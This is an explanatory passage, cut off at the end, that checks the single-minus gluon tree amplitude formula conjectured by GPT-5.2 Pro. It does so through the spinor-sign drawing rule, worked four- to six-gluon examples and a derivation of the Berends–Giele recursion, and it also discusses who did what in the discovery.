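# Checking GPT-5.2's gluon amplitude formula with Berends–Giele recursion and soft theorems

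## What was claimed and what there is to check

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. To predict how gluons scatter off one another, physicists calculate scattering amplitudes, complex numbers that depend on the gluons' momenta and whose squared magnitudes give probabilities. Textbooks have long set one family, the single-minus amplitudes, to zero at the leading order of approximation. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that these amplitudes can be nonzero when the momenta line up in a particular way. They also gave a one-line formula for any number of gluons in part of that configuration.

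Four of the preprint's five authors are theoretical physicists: Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of Cambridge and Andrew Strominger of Harvard. The fifth, Kevin Weil, signed on behalf of OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula, and a second, unreleased OpenAI model proved it. The physicists then checked it against the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds amplitudes for many gluons from those for fewer, and against the soft theorem, which determines how an amplitude behaves as one gluon's momentum goes to zero. Readers can repeat both checks by hand.

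### Gluons, helicity and spinor brackets

A gluon has plus helicity if its spin points along its direction of motion and minus helicity if its spin points against it. Physicists treat all n gluons alike in calculations, for instance as outgoing, so an incoming gluon of one helicity counts as an outgoing gluon of the other. Under such a convention, a single-minus amplitude has one minus-helicity gluon and n−1 plus-helicity gluons.

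To calculate an amplitude, a physicist draws every way the particles can interact, translates each drawing (a Feynman diagram) into an expression and adds up the expressions. Diagrams without closed loops make up the tree level, which usually contributes most and is the only level the new formula covers. Comparisons with collider data also need diagrams with up to three loops, as Krys, a former doctoral student in this field, explains in the essay *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*.

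Gluons also carry colour, the strong force's version of electric charge. At tree level, the full amplitude is a sum over the cyclic orders of the gluons. Each term is a colour factor times a colour-ordered amplitude, which depends only on momenta and helicities. Each colour-ordered amplitude has a fixed order of gluons. In the order 1, 2, …, n, for example, gluon 3 has neighbours 2 and 4.

The momentum p of a massless particle satisfies p² = 0 and factorises into two spinors, p = λλ̃, with two components each. Two gluons i and j have two antisymmetric spinor products, the angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ of λ_i and λ_j and the square bracket [ij] of λ̃_i and λ̃_j. Multiplying the brackets gives the square of the summed momenta, (p_i + p_j)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]. Much of the field's interest in short formulas goes back to these brackets. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor found that, for any number n of gluons,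 the amplitude with exactly two minus-helicity gluons r and s is ⟨rs⟩⁴ divided by ⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨n1⟩, up to a constant and a factor that enforces momentum conservation.

In ordinary spacetime, with real momenta, λ̃ is the complex conjugate of λ up to a sign, so ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] can only vanish together. In Klein signature, which has two time directions and two space directions, λ and λ̃ are real and independent, so all the angle brackets can vanish while the square brackets do not. Guevara and colleagues call this the half-collinear regime. No collider can reach it, but the theory's equations still make sense there, and theorists study it to understand the structure of the amplitudes.

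A choice of frame makes the regime easy to picture. Guevara and colleagues write

λ_i = (1, z_i),  λ̃_i = ω_i (1, z̃_i),

so that ⟨ij⟩ = z_i − z_j and [ij] = ω_i ω_j (z̃_i − z̃_j). The number ω_i plays the part of a frequency and can have either sign. In the half-collinear regime all the z_i are equal, and conservation of momentum shrinks to λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_n = 0. What remains is a set of n arrows in a plane that close up into a polygon. The sign of [ij], written sg_{ij}, then has a plain meaning: it is +1 if the shorter turn from arrow i to arrow j runs clockwise, and −1 if it runs anticlockwise (with ω along the horizontal axis and ωz̃ along the vertical).

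### The vanishing argument and its loophole

Each gluon enters an amplitude through its momentum and through a polarisation vector, which encodes the helicity. The polarisation vectors are not unique. They contain reference spinors that the person calculating may choose freely, because the amplitude comes out the same for every permitted choice. With minus helicity for gluon 1 and plus helicity for the gluons a = 2, …, n, the vectors are

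ε_1⁻ = √2 |r]⟨1| / [r1],  ε_a⁺ = √2 |a]⟨r| / ⟨ra⟩,

where |r] and |r⟩ are the reference spinors. The product of two such vectors is proportional to the bracket of their angle parts times the bracket of their square parts. Two plus vectors therefore give a factor ⟨rr⟩, which is zero by antisymmetry. The minus vector and a plus vector give ⟨1r⟩[ra], and the choice |r⟩ = |1⟩ makes that zero too. All n polarisation vectors are now orthogonal to one another.

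An amplitude is a number and contains each polarisation vector exactly once, so each of these vectors must pair with another polarisation vector or a momentum. Momenta in the numerator come only from the vertices, at most one from each, and a tree diagram with n external gluons has at most n−2 vertices. With n polarisation vectors and at most n−2 momenta, at least two polarisation vectors must pair with each other. Their product is zero, so every diagram is zero. This argument fails with two minus-helicity gluons, because one pair of polarisation vectors can then have a nonzero product, and n−2 momenta are just enough for the other n−2 vectors.

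This argument fails in the half-collinear regime because of the denominator of ε_a⁺. Choosing |r⟩ = |1⟩ turns ⟨ra⟩ into ⟨1a⟩, which is zero in this regime, so the polarisation vector is infinite and the choice is not allowed. Any permitted choice leaves ⟨1r⟩ nonzero. The minus vector can then have a nonzero product with a plus vector, so the count no longer forces the amplitude to be zero. Whether the amplitude is in fact nonzero still has to be calculated.

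The single-minus three-gluon amplitude has long been standard, and its factors δ(⟨12⟩) δ(⟨13⟩) restrict it to configurations where all angle brackets vanish. According to Guevara and colleagues, an induction shows that the n-gluon amplitude can also be nonzero only in such configurations. In a footnote, they credit Edward Witten with the related remark that single-minus tree amplitudes are localized at a point in twistor space, which provides another way to describe massless momenta.

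In a comment on the 4gravitons blog post *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026), Vasily Sotnikov argued that the result should surprise nobody who works with helicity amplitudes, since the three-gluon amplitude exists for essentially the same reason. Sotnikov also disliked the suggestion that everyone had been wrong for decades. The blogger, an amplitudes physicist, replied that few people had probably thought it through, and wondered how direct the link to three gluons really is. Counting conditions helps answer that question. Half-collinearity imposes n−1 conditions on the λ's, and momentum conservation then adds two, for a total of n+1. Momentum conservation alone imposes four. The two totals agree for n = 3, so three gluons can be half-collinear without further tuning, but larger n requires n−3 additional conditions. The three-gluon case points to the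 loophole but does not give the amplitude for more gluons.

### The stripped amplitude, the region R1 and the formula

Because the amplitude is nonzero only on this restricted set, it is a spike (a product of delta functions) rather than an ordinary function. In the frame above, Guevara and colleagues write the full amplitude as

𝒜_n = i^(2−n) · A_{1…n} · δ(z_1 − z_2) ⋯ δ(z_1 − z_n) · δ²(λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_n).

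The delta functions specify only where the amplitude can be nonzero. All the information about its size is in the factor A_{1…n}, the stripped amplitude, which depends only on the signs of square brackets. It stays constant as the arrows move until a relevant bracket changes sign, at which point it can jump. The places where such a sign changes are called walls, and the regions between them are called chambers.

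For three and four gluons the stripped amplitude is short:

A_{123} = sg_{12}

A_{1234} = ½ (sg_{23} sg_{41} + sg_{12} sg_{34}).

For five gluons, the expression has eight terms, with signs such as sg_{2,34}, the sign of the bracket of λ̃_2 with λ̃_3 + λ̃_4. For six, it has 32 terms and fills a good part of a page, and the paper follows it with the comment "Clearly a more concise formula is needed!"

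They found one by restricting to the decay region R1, the part of the half-collinear regime in which, in at least one frame, ω_1 is negative and ω_2, …, ω_n are all positive. This looks like one minus-helicity gluon coming in and decaying into n−1 plus-helicity gluons. With two time directions, "coming in" has no frame-independent meaning, so the definition requires only that some such frame exists. In terms of arrows, there must be a straight line through the origin with arrow 1 on one side and all the others on the other side. Since the arrows add up to zero, it is enough that arrows 2 to n fit into one half-plane; arrow 1 then points into the opposite one. Two arrows fit into a half-plane unless they point in exactly opposite directions, so R1 is essentially the whole regime for three gluons, but it is a real restriction for four or more.

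In R1 the four-gluon expression becomes a product,

A_{1234} = ¼ (sg_{12} + sg_{23}) (sg_{34} + sg_{41}),

and the 32 terms for six gluons become a product of four brackets with two signs in each, divided by 16. The first bracket is again sg_{12} + sg_{23} and the last is sg_{56} + sg_{61}. The two in between pair the sign for two neighbouring gluons with the sign for gluon 1 and a partial sum, as in sg_{34} + sg_{1,23}.

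The conjecture of GPT-5.2 Pro, Eq. (39) of the preprint, continues the pattern to every n:

A_{1…n} = 2^(2−n) ∏ (sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m}), with m running from 2 to n−1.

The second sign in each factor, sg_{1,2…m}, is the sign of the bracket of λ̃_1 with the partial sum λ̃_2 + … + λ̃_m. In the last factor, m = n−1, that partial sum equals −λ̃_1 − λ̃_n by momentum conservation, so the sign is sg_{n1}, which gives the sg_{41} and sg_{61} above. The first sign in each factor gives the direction of the turn from arrow m to arrow m+1, and the second gives the direction of the turn from arrow 1 to the sum of arrows 2 to m. If the two directions are the same, the factor is 2 or −2. If they differ, the factor is zero, and so is the whole amplitude. The power of two in front cancels the size of the n−2 factors, so the stripped amplitude in R1 is always 1, 0 or −1.

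The hard part was getting to the products for up to six gluons. Once they are listed together, the formula for all n is easy to guess, and 4gravitons called that step "pretty easy to do". But four cases don't prove the formula for every n, however regular the pattern looks.

### Who did what, and in which order

The fullest account comes from Lupsasca, who told the story in May 2026 on a podcast, Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*. An unofficial transcript exists as StationLM's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026). By this account Guevara, Skinner and Strominger had seen about a year earlier that the vanishing argument has a gap. Guevara then worked out the amplitudes by hand up to six gluons, and the three spent the rest of the year looking for a simple form. They also tried ChatGPT, in the spring before the breakthrough. "It just fumbled," Strominger said in the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot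 be a co-author?*

Lupsasca, once Strominger's doctoral student, had joined OpenAI in October 2025 and invited Strominger to bring along an open problem. They started on it a week before the visit. According to the StationLM transcript, they gave GPT-5.2 Pro the five-gluon expression and asked for a simplification. The model responded with a special region in which a product of three factors replaced the eight terms. At some point it reported having written Python code that ran through about 5,000 cases. The six-gluon expression simplified in the same way. When they asked for the general case, the model proposed the product formula but could not prove it. Each of these exchanges took about twenty minutes.

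So the physicists turned to an internal OpenAI system that could work on one problem for much longer. About twelve hours later it returned the same formula with a proof. The Harvard Gazette reports that the group then spent a week breaking the solution down, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. The preprint appeared on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), followed a day later.

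The accounts agree on this outline but differ in some details, including who found the region R1. The preprint doesn't state who found it, and OpenAI wrote only that GPT-5.2 Pro had greatly reduced the complexity of the expressions. Lupsasca credited the model but added that there had been a lot of back and forth. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a digest from a competitor of OpenAI, credits the physicists with choosing the kinematic regime. That is right for the half-collinear regime, which they had a year before any model helped. R1 is a smaller region inside that regime, and the podcast's web page conflates the two.

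Accounts also differ on what the internal system was given. Lupsasca said that the team posed the whole problem afresh, told the system which region to look at and withheld the formula. 4gravitons inferred from the public descriptions that the system had started from the same expressions for three to six gluons as GPT-5.2 Pro, with a more specific prompt. Either way, the system's result is weaker evidence for the formula than the same result from an outside group would be, because both runs used OpenAI models and a problem posed by the same physicists. It is still some evidence, because a mistake in simplifying the six-gluon expression, for example, would probably not have occurred twice in the same way.

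Sources also describe the prover differently. Guevara and colleagues call it "a new internal OpenAI model". OpenAI called it "an internal scaffolded version of GPT‑5.2", which suggests an existing model inside software that organises long runs. Strominger called it "Super Chat", and Krys wondered whether it was several models working in parallel. This means that no outsider can rerun the experiment, though it doesn't affect whether the formula is right.

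### What is in print about the checking

The official texts are oddly vague about who verified the result. The preprint's introduction says the solution was "checked by hand using the Berends–Giele recursion", but not by whom. The announcement's two sentences about the recursion and the soft theorem don't name anyone either; only its subtitle says the formula was "verified by the authors". The Harvard Gazette attributes the checking to the group as a whole. Later in the preprint, where they outline the paper, Guevara and colleagues write that "we verify" the guess directly with the recursion. It is fair to conclude that the physicists did the checking, but these sources don't specify which of them checked what.

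It is harder to tell whether the proof and the recursion check were two pieces of work or one. OpenAI described them as separate events, with the internal system producing a proof before the verification against the recursion. But the preprint contains a single argument for the formula, which starts from the recursion, shows that almost all of its terms vanish in R1, and gets the product formula from the one that remains. Lupsasca said in the StationLM transcript that this part of the paper is "basically what came out of the AI". The check by hand may therefore have been a careful reading of the model's proof rather than an independent derivation. That would still be a real check, since a competent reader can check a proof line by line.

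The printed proof is also a sketch, as the preprint itself says. Two appendices derive the recursion in some detail, but several later steps are asserted with phrases such as "one readily finds". Krys, who spent four years on amplitudes of this kind, could follow most of the proof with serious effort but could not fully follow the first step, in which one of the recursion's two vertex functions vanishes. OpenAI called the argument a "formal proof", which in mathematics can mean a proof verified by computer, but neither the announcement nor the preprint mentions a proof assistant.

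There is even less to check for the soft theorem. Guevara and colleagues state the theorem and report that the product formula satisfies it, directly for the last gluon and "with some more work" for every other gluon except gluon 1, but they do not show that work. They also list other properties the amplitudes must have, including cyclic symmetry and two sets of relations between different colour orders (the U(1) decoupling and Kleiss–Kuijf identities). They say they confirmed all of these by explicit calculation for the general solution of the recursion, and that the details will appear elsewhere.

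No one published the prompts, the models' replies or a log of the twelve-hour run. 4gravitons, who once helped to mentor Guevara and did not suspect that the authors were hiding anything, thought this was normal for a physics paper but inappropriate for one that a company uses to show off a technology. 4gravitons ends the post by asking what the internal model's prompt was, whether the first attempt succeeded without retries or feedback, and what the run cost, all of which a log would show. Three weeks after the gluon preprint, the same authors extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. This time OpenAI's announcement, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), linked to a transcript of the initial exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro.

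On the podcast, Lupsasca defended the missing logs by saying that the gluon paper is about physics, and that nobody reading a twenty-year-old paper cares which floppy disks its authors used. That seems right if the question is only whether the formula is true. Eq. (39) gives a definite prediction for every set of arrows in R1, so the logs hardly matter for judging it, though they matter a great deal for judging how much the models did alone. The missing soft-limit calculation is a more practical problem for readers who want to repeat the checks, because they have to work it out from scratch.

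## Evaluating the formula on explicit momenta

The product formula contains only signs, so evaluating it takes squared paper and a little multiplication. Write each arrow in components, λ̃_a = (ω_a, ω_a z̃_a), so that z̃_a is its slope. For two arrows with components (x_a, y_a) and (x_b, y_b), the square bracket is then

[ab] = y_a x_b − x_a y_b.

In the frame that defines R1, arrows 2 to n all point to the right and arrow 1 points to the left. If arrows 2 to n fit into some other half-plane, we can rotate all the arrows together until these point right, because a rotation leaves every bracket unchanged.

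### From signs to a drawing

Arrows 2 to n, laid tip to tail from the origin, form a path. All n arrows add up to zero, so the path ends at −λ̃_1. The chord is the straight line from the origin to this endpoint. The path has n−2 corners, one for each factor of the formula. Factor m belongs to the corner between arrows m and m+1.

The first sign in that factor, sg_{m,m+1}, is the sign of z̃_m − z̃_{m+1}, because both ω's are positive. It is +1 if the path bends down at the corner and −1 if it bends up.

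The second sign, sg_{1,2…m}, shows which side of the chord the corner is on. The corner is at the partial sum λ̃_2 + … + λ̃_m = (x, y), and the path ends at (X, Y). Then λ̃_1 = (−X, −Y), and the bracket of λ̃_1 with the partial sum is Xy − Yx. This is positive if y/x > Y/X, which means the corner is above the chord.

Each factor, including its own ½, is therefore +1 if the corner lies above the chord and the path bends down there, −1 if the corner lies below the chord and the path bends up, and 0 if the path bends away from the chord.

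The formula therefore gives a stripped amplitude of (−1)^k if the path bends back towards the chord at every corner, where k is the number of corners below the chord. If the path bends away at even one corner, the amplitude is zero.

### Four gluons

Let the three outgoing gluons all have ω = 1. Each arrow then extends the path one unit to the right, so its slope equals its vertical step.

With slopes (z̃_2, z̃_3, z̃_4) = (3, 0, −1), the path runs through (1, 3) and (2, 3) to (3, 2). The chord has height 2/3 at the first corner and 4/3 at the second, so both corners lie above it. The path bends down at both, and the amplitude is 1.

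Slopes (0, 3, −1) are the same steps in a different order, so the path ends at the same point. The first corner is now (1, 0), below the chord, where the path bends up. The second corner is still (2, 3), where the path bends down. One corner lies below the chord, so the amplitude is −1.

With slopes (1, 3, −3), the path runs through (1, 1) and (2, 4) to (3, 1). The first corner lies above the chord, which has height 1/3 there, but the path bends up at that corner, so the amplitude is zero regardless of the second corner.

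The physicists' hand calculation gave ½ (sg_{23} sg_{41} + sg_{12} sg_{34}) for four gluons, with no restriction to R1. It yields the same three values:

| Slopes | sg_{12} | sg_{23} | sg_{34} | sg_{41} | Hand-calculated expression | Drawing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −1) | + | + | + | + | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 3, −1) | − | − | + | + | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 3, −3) | + | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |

Three agreements could be luck, but for four gluons a short argument covers all of R1. Multiply out the product formula and subtract it from the hand-calculated expression. The difference is

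¼ (sg_{12} − sg_{23}) (sg_{34} − sg_{41}),

which is nonzero only if the path bends away from the chord at both corners. That can't happen. Suppose the first corner lies above the chord and the path bends up there. Then the second corner lies even farther above the chord, and the last arrow has to come down to the chord's end, so the path bends down at the second corner. If the first corner lies below the chord, the same argument works upside down.

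The two expressions can differ outside R1. For λ̃_1 = (1, 0), λ̃_2 = (1, −2), λ̃_3 = (1, 1) and λ̃_4 = (−3, 1), the hand-calculated expression gives −1, while the product formula gives 0. The product formula does not apply directly here because gluon 4, rather than gluon 1, has negative ω. Guevara and colleagues note that cyclic symmetry extends the formula to such regions if the cyclic order starts at the gluon with negative ω, which then takes the place of gluon 1. In this example the path then consists of arrows 1, 2 and 3, with slopes 0, −2 and 1. It bends back towards the chord at both corners, one of which is below the chord, and the formula gives −1, in agreement with the hand-calculated expression.

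For four gluons this trick reaches every configuration apart from borderline cases. The four angles between neighbouring arrows add up to 360°, so some two adjacent angles add up to more than 180°. Without the arrow between them, the other three fit into a half-plane. From n = 5 on, the trick can fail. If five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon, any four of them spread over 216°, so the product formula gives no answer, whichever gluon comes first.

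### Walls, and why the frequencies matter

In the third example, the amplitude jumps as the slope t of arrow 2 varies while the slopes of arrows 3 and 4 stay at 3 and −3. The amplitude is −1 for t between −9 and 0, zero for t between 0 and 3, and 1 for t above 3. At t = 0, the first corner crosses the chord. At t = 3, arrows 2 and 3 become parallel, and the bend at the first corner changes direction.

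In both cases, three corners of the closed polygon (the path together with its chord) lie on a line. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) uses the same polygon, whose edges are the λ̃'s, to study the amplitude more generally. It derives laws for how the amplitude changes when the polygon passes through such an alignment.

On a wall, the formula's value depends on the value assigned to the sign of zero. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, allow a sign to be 0 as well as +1 or −1. With that choice, the amplitude at t = 0 is −½, halfway between its values on the two sides. They also call the stripped amplitude a piecewise-constant integer, but under this convention that is true inside the chambers and not on this wall. Test momenta should therefore stay away from the walls.

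The sign for two outgoing gluons depends only on the slopes. With more gluons, the arrows' lengths can matter too, because a corner's position depends on the lengths of the arrows before it and the chord depends on all of them. For example, the amplitude was zero for slopes (1, 3, −3) with ω_3 = 1. If we raise ω_3 to 3 and keep the arrow slopes fixed, the path runs through (1, 1) and (4, 10) to (5, 7). The steeper chord now passes above the first corner, so the upward bend there is towards the chord, and the amplitude becomes −1.

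### Five gluons, both ways

For five gluons, take

λ̃_2 = (1, 1), λ̃_3 = (1, −3), λ̃_4 = (1, 4), λ̃_5 = (1, −2), λ̃_1 = (−4, 0).

The chord lies along the horizontal axis, and the path has corners at (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 2). It bends down at the first corner, up at the second and down at the third, each time back towards the chord. One corner lies below the chord, so the rule gives −1.

The expression that the physicists worked out by hand is longer. With its eight terms grouped by common factors, it reads

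A_{12345} = ¼ [ sg_{51} (sg_{34} sg_{2,34} + sg_{23} sg_{23,4} − sg_{2,34} sg_{23,4})
 + sg_{45} (sg_{12} sg_{12,3} + sg_{23} sg_{1,23} − sg_{12,3} sg_{1,23})
 + sg_{12,34} (sg_{51} sg_{45} + sg_{12} sg_{34}) ].

A label such as 12,34 refers to the bracket of λ̃_1 + λ̃_2 with λ̃_3 + λ̃_4. The expression needs ten brackets in all:

| Bracket | [12] | [23] | [34] | [45] | [51] | [1,23] | [12,3] | [2,34] | [23,4] | [12,34] |
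|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 4 | −7 | 6 | 8 | −8 | −8 | 1 | −10 | 5 |

Multiplied out from left to right, the eight terms are −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 and −1. They add up to −4, and a quarter of that is −1. The product formula needs only six of the ten brackets:

⅛ (sg_{12} + sg_{23}) (sg_{34} + sg_{1,23}) (sg_{45} + sg_{51}) = ⅛ · 2 · (−2) · 2 = −1.

The four brackets that drop out are 12 with 3, 2 with 34, 23 with 4, and 12 with 34. None of them is zero here, so the terms that contain them must combine into something simpler. Guevara and colleagues say this simplification uses momentum conservation, spinor identities and the fact that some signs depend only on slopes, but they don't show the steps.

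The first three terms show how such a step can go. They share the factor sg_{51}, and what multiplies it is

sg_{34} sg_{2,34} + sg_{23} sg_{23,4} − sg_{2,34} sg_{23,4}.

In R1 this three-term sum always equals sg_{23} sg_{34}. The difference between the two is the product (sg_{2,34} − sg_{23}) (sg_{23,4} − sg_{34}), up to a sign. The first factor is nonzero only if the slope of arrow 2 lies between the slope of arrow 3 and that of arrows 3 and 4 combined, which would make arrow 2 closer in slope to arrow 3 than arrow 4 is. The second factor is nonzero only if arrow 4 is the closer one. Both can't be true, so at least one factor is zero and the sum reduces to one term. In the example above, −1 − 1 + 1 equals sg_{51} sg_{23} sg_{34} = −1.

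### Six gluons and the slide into a pattern

The hand-calculated expressions for three, four, five and six gluons have 1, 2, 8 and 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro's simplified versions in R1 have 1, 2, 3 and 4 factors. The three-gluon version is longer than the original, since it replaces sg_{12} with ½ (sg_{12} + sg_{23}). The two forms agree because momentum conservation makes [12] and [23] equal for three gluons. The longer form is useful only because it fits the pattern of the other cases.

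Testing the six-gluon case requires an accurate copy of its 32 terms, but software that extracts text from the preprint's PDF can scramble them beyond use. It can also change sg_{51} to sg_{54} in the last factor of the five-gluon product. The second error is easy to spot because sg_{45} + sg_{54} is always zero, which would make the five-gluon amplitude vanish throughout R1. The LaTeX source has sg_{51} and all 32 terms. It appears at the start of the transcript of a GPT-5.2 Pro session that OpenAI (2026) released with the graviton paper.

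Slopes that fall from each arrow to the next, such as 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 with every ω = 1, give a quick test for copying errors. The path is an arch above the chord, so the drawing rule gives 1. Every sign inside the terms of the long expressions is also +1, so evaluating them only requires counting terms. The six-gluon expression has 20 terms with a plus in front and 12 with a minus, which gives (20 − 12)/8 = 1. The five-gluon expression has six and two, which gives (6 − 2)/4 = 1. A copy with a missing term or a wrong sign in front of one fails this test, but a copy with a wrong label inside a term may still pass.

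Inserting a flat arrow into the five-gluon example gives a harder case, with slopes 1, −3, 4, 0 and −2, every ω = 1 again, and λ̃_1 = (−5, 0). The corners have heights 1, −2, 2 and 2. The path bends back towards the chord at all four corners, and one corner lies below the chord, so the rule gives −1. In the long expression, 12 terms equal +1 and 20 equal −1. Their sum is −8, and dividing by 8 also gives −1.

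One such calculation checks the formula throughout the chamber containing its momenta. For any fixed n there are only finitely many chambers, so a computer could check the formula completely for five or six gluons by testing one example in each. Examples where the amplitude is nonzero are better tests, because where it is zero, a wrong formula built from similar factors would often be zero too.

These checks cannot test the seven-gluon formula, however many are run. The four matching cases are also weaker evidence for the general rule than they might seem. The first and last factors look much the same at every n. The factors in between, where the partial sums first appear as such, occur only three times: sg_{34} + sg_{1,23} for both five and six gluons, and sg_{45} + sg_{1,234} for six. The seven-gluon formula has a factor sg_{56} + sg_{1,2345}, and the shorter cases can't show whether it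 is right.

The long expressions also acquire new kinds of sign as n grows. At n = 6, for instance, sg_{2,345} and sg_{23,45} appear for the first time, and in R1 both drop out of the answer. At n = 7 the calculation can bring in sg_{2,3456} and sg_{23,456}. The cancellation at n = 6 involved only the terms present there, so it doesn't show that these new ones also drop out, though the results for five and six gluons make that reasonable to expect. Settling the question for every n requires a rule that generates the amplitude for any number of gluons.

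## Deriving the recursion that the formula must satisfy

Frits Berends and Walter Giele published such a rule, the Berends–Giele recursion, in 1988. Guevara and colleagues adapted it to the half-collinear regime, where it determines the stripped amplitude for every n. The product formula is right only if it agrees with this recursion everywhere in R1.

### The off-shell current

The recursion is built from off-shell currents. *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* (Dixon, 1996) defines the off-shell current as the sum of all colour-ordered Feynman diagrams with gluons 1 to m and one extra leg. Momentum conservation fixes the extra leg's momentum p, so p² need not be zero. The current also includes the extra leg's propagator, the factor 1/p² that a diagram contains for each internal line.

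In each diagram, the extra leg leads to a vertex where three or four lines meet. Each of the other lines at this vertex leads to a smaller tree that ends on its own block of consecutive gluons. The sum of all possible trees for a block is that block's current. The current for gluons 1 to m is therefore a sum over the ways of cutting the list into two or three consecutive blocks. Each term multiplies the blocks' currents by the vertex and by 1/p².

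Every diagram occurs exactly once in this sum, because it has only one first vertex and one set of blocks behind it. The recursion is therefore equivalent to adding up Feynman diagrams, but it needs less bookkeeping. With three-line vertices alone, ten gluons have 1,430 colour-ordered diagrams, but the recursion needs currents for only 36 blocks of two or more gluons.

Multiplying a current by p² removes the last propagator. Attaching the last gluon's polarisation vector and letting p² go to zero then gives the amplitude. Berends and Giele used this method to prove the Parke–Taylor formula. Parke and Taylor had guessed the formula for every n from its behaviour for nearly parallel momenta and from a relation between colour orders. As with GPT-5.2's formula, the recursion later confirmed the guess.

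### One vertex is enough

Only one type of vertex contributes to single-minus tree amplitudes in light-cone gauge, which is one way of removing the redundancy in the gluon field. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (Miller, 2026) shows this by counting helicities. The vertices have helicities ++−, −−+ and ++−−, and each internal line joins a plus end to a minus end. Attaching a new vertex to a diagram therefore uses up one end of each kind. A vertex with two minus legs adds an external minus gluon, while a ++− vertex leaves their number unchanged, so a tree with a single minus gluon can contain only ++− vertices.

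Dixon's version of the calculation keeps the usual Feynman rules and gives all plus gluons the same reference spinor |r⟩. The four-gluon vertex and one of the three terms of the three-gluon vertex then contain the factor ⟨rr⟩ = 0, so they vanish.

The theory with only the ++− vertex is called self-dual Yang–Mills theory. Cangemi, in *Self-dual Yang-Mills Theory and One-Loop Maximally Helicity Violating Multi-Gluon Amplitudes*, solved its equation of motion order by order in the strength of the interaction and identified the steps with the Berends–Giele recursion. In the frame with λ_i = (1, z_i), the vertex for two blocks is simply the square bracket of their summed λ̃'s. Guevara and colleagues start from the recursion in this form:

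F_{1…m} = 1/(p²_{1…m} + iε) · Σ_j [λ̃_{1…j}, λ̃_{j+1…m}] F_{1…j} F_{j+1…m}.

Here F is the current, with F = 1 for a single gluon, and λ̃_{1…j} is short for λ̃_1 + … + λ̃_j. The cut position j runs from 1 to m−1. The small imaginary term iε follows Feynman's rule for handling p² = 0, though other rules are possible in Klein signature.

Here the minus-helicity gluon is the extra leg, so it comes last, with n = m+1, instead of first. The stripped amplitude is the same either way, because the λ̃'s of the three lines at a vertex, K, L and M, add up to zero. This makes [K, L], [L, M] and [M, K] equal, so the vertex has the same value whichever of its legs has minus helicity.

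As long as neighbouring z's differ, iε plays no role and the solution is short:

F_{1…m} = 1 / ((z_1 − z_2)(z_2 − z_3) ⋯ (z_{m−1} − z_m)).

To check it, insert it on the right-hand side of the recursion. The term for cut j lacks the factor z_j − z_{j+1} in its denominator, so the solution works if

p²_{1…m} = Σ_j (z_j − z_{j+1}) [λ̃_{1…j}, λ̃_{j+1…m}].

This is true because the bracket [ik], with i < k, appears once for every cut between gluons i and k. The differences of z at those cuts add up to z_i − z_k, and the sum of (z_i − z_k)[ik] over all pairs is p².

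For three or more plus gluons, the solution has no factor 1/p² to cancel the p² that removes the last propagator, so the amplitude goes to zero as p² does. This is the old vanishing result, derived without choosing reference spinors. Cangemi drew the same conclusion, but also noted that the vertex for three massless gluons does not vanish in a spacetime with two time directions. Miller points out that the argument fails if all the angle brackets vanish, because the current is then infinite. The product of p² and the current becomes zero times infinity, and only the iε can determine its value.

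### Four gluons, one diagram at a time

For very small ε,

1/(x + iε) = PV(1/x) − (i/2) δ(x).

The first part, the principal value, is the ordinary pole 1/x with a symmetric gap cut out around x = 0. The second part is a spike at x = 0. In the preprint's convention, δ(x) has area 2π rather than 1.

Four gluons have two colour-ordered diagrams. Either gluons 1 and 2 meet first, or gluons 2 and 3 do. Without the last propagator, the two diagrams add up to

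[12,3] [12] / (p²_{12} + iε) + [1,23] [23] / (p²_{23} + iε).

The amplitude is −i times this sum, times the delta functions for momentum conservation.

Take the pole parts first. Since p²_{12} = (z_1 − z_2)[12], the brackets [12] and [23] cancel. Momentum conservation also makes [12,3] equal to [34] and [1,23] equal to [41], which leaves

[34]/(z_1 − z_2) + [41]/(z_2 − z_3).

Over a common denominator, the numerator is (z_2 − z_3)[34] + (z_1 − z_2)[41], which is zero by momentum conservation, so the ordinary poles cancel between the two diagrams.

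The spikes do not cancel. In the first diagram, [12] δ(p²_{12}) equals sg_{12} δ(z_1 − z_2), because rescaling the argument of a delta function divides the function by the absolute value of the factor. The other bracket, [12,3] = [34], also reduces to its sign. Momentum conservation requires both Σ λ̃_i = 0 and Σ z_i λ̃_i = 0, and when z_1 = z_2, the delta functions for the second condition become δ(z_1 − z_4) δ(z_3 − z_4) divided by |[12,3]|.

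The first diagram thus contributes ½ sg_{12} sg_{34} to the stripped amplitude, and the second contributes ½ sg_{23} sg_{41}. The ½ comes from the −i/2 in front of the spike, and the powers of i go into the prefactor i^(2−n). The sum is the four-gluon expression given earlier. Serrani and Skvortsov (2026) derive it the same way in *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories*.

According to Brandhuber and colleagues, every tree amplitude in Klein signature has such spikes in the half-collinear regime, including those with two minus-helicity gluons. Single-minus amplitudes consist only of these spikes, because their ordinary part is zero.

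With five gluons, the cancellation of poles is no longer complete. There are five diagrams with two propagators each. If both propagators are replaced by their spikes, each diagram gives ¼ times the product of the signs at its three vertices. The diagram in which 1 meets 2 and 3 meets 4, for example, gives ¼ sg_{12} sg_{34} sg_{12,34}. These account for five of the eight terms in the hand-calculated A_{12345}. The remaining three are

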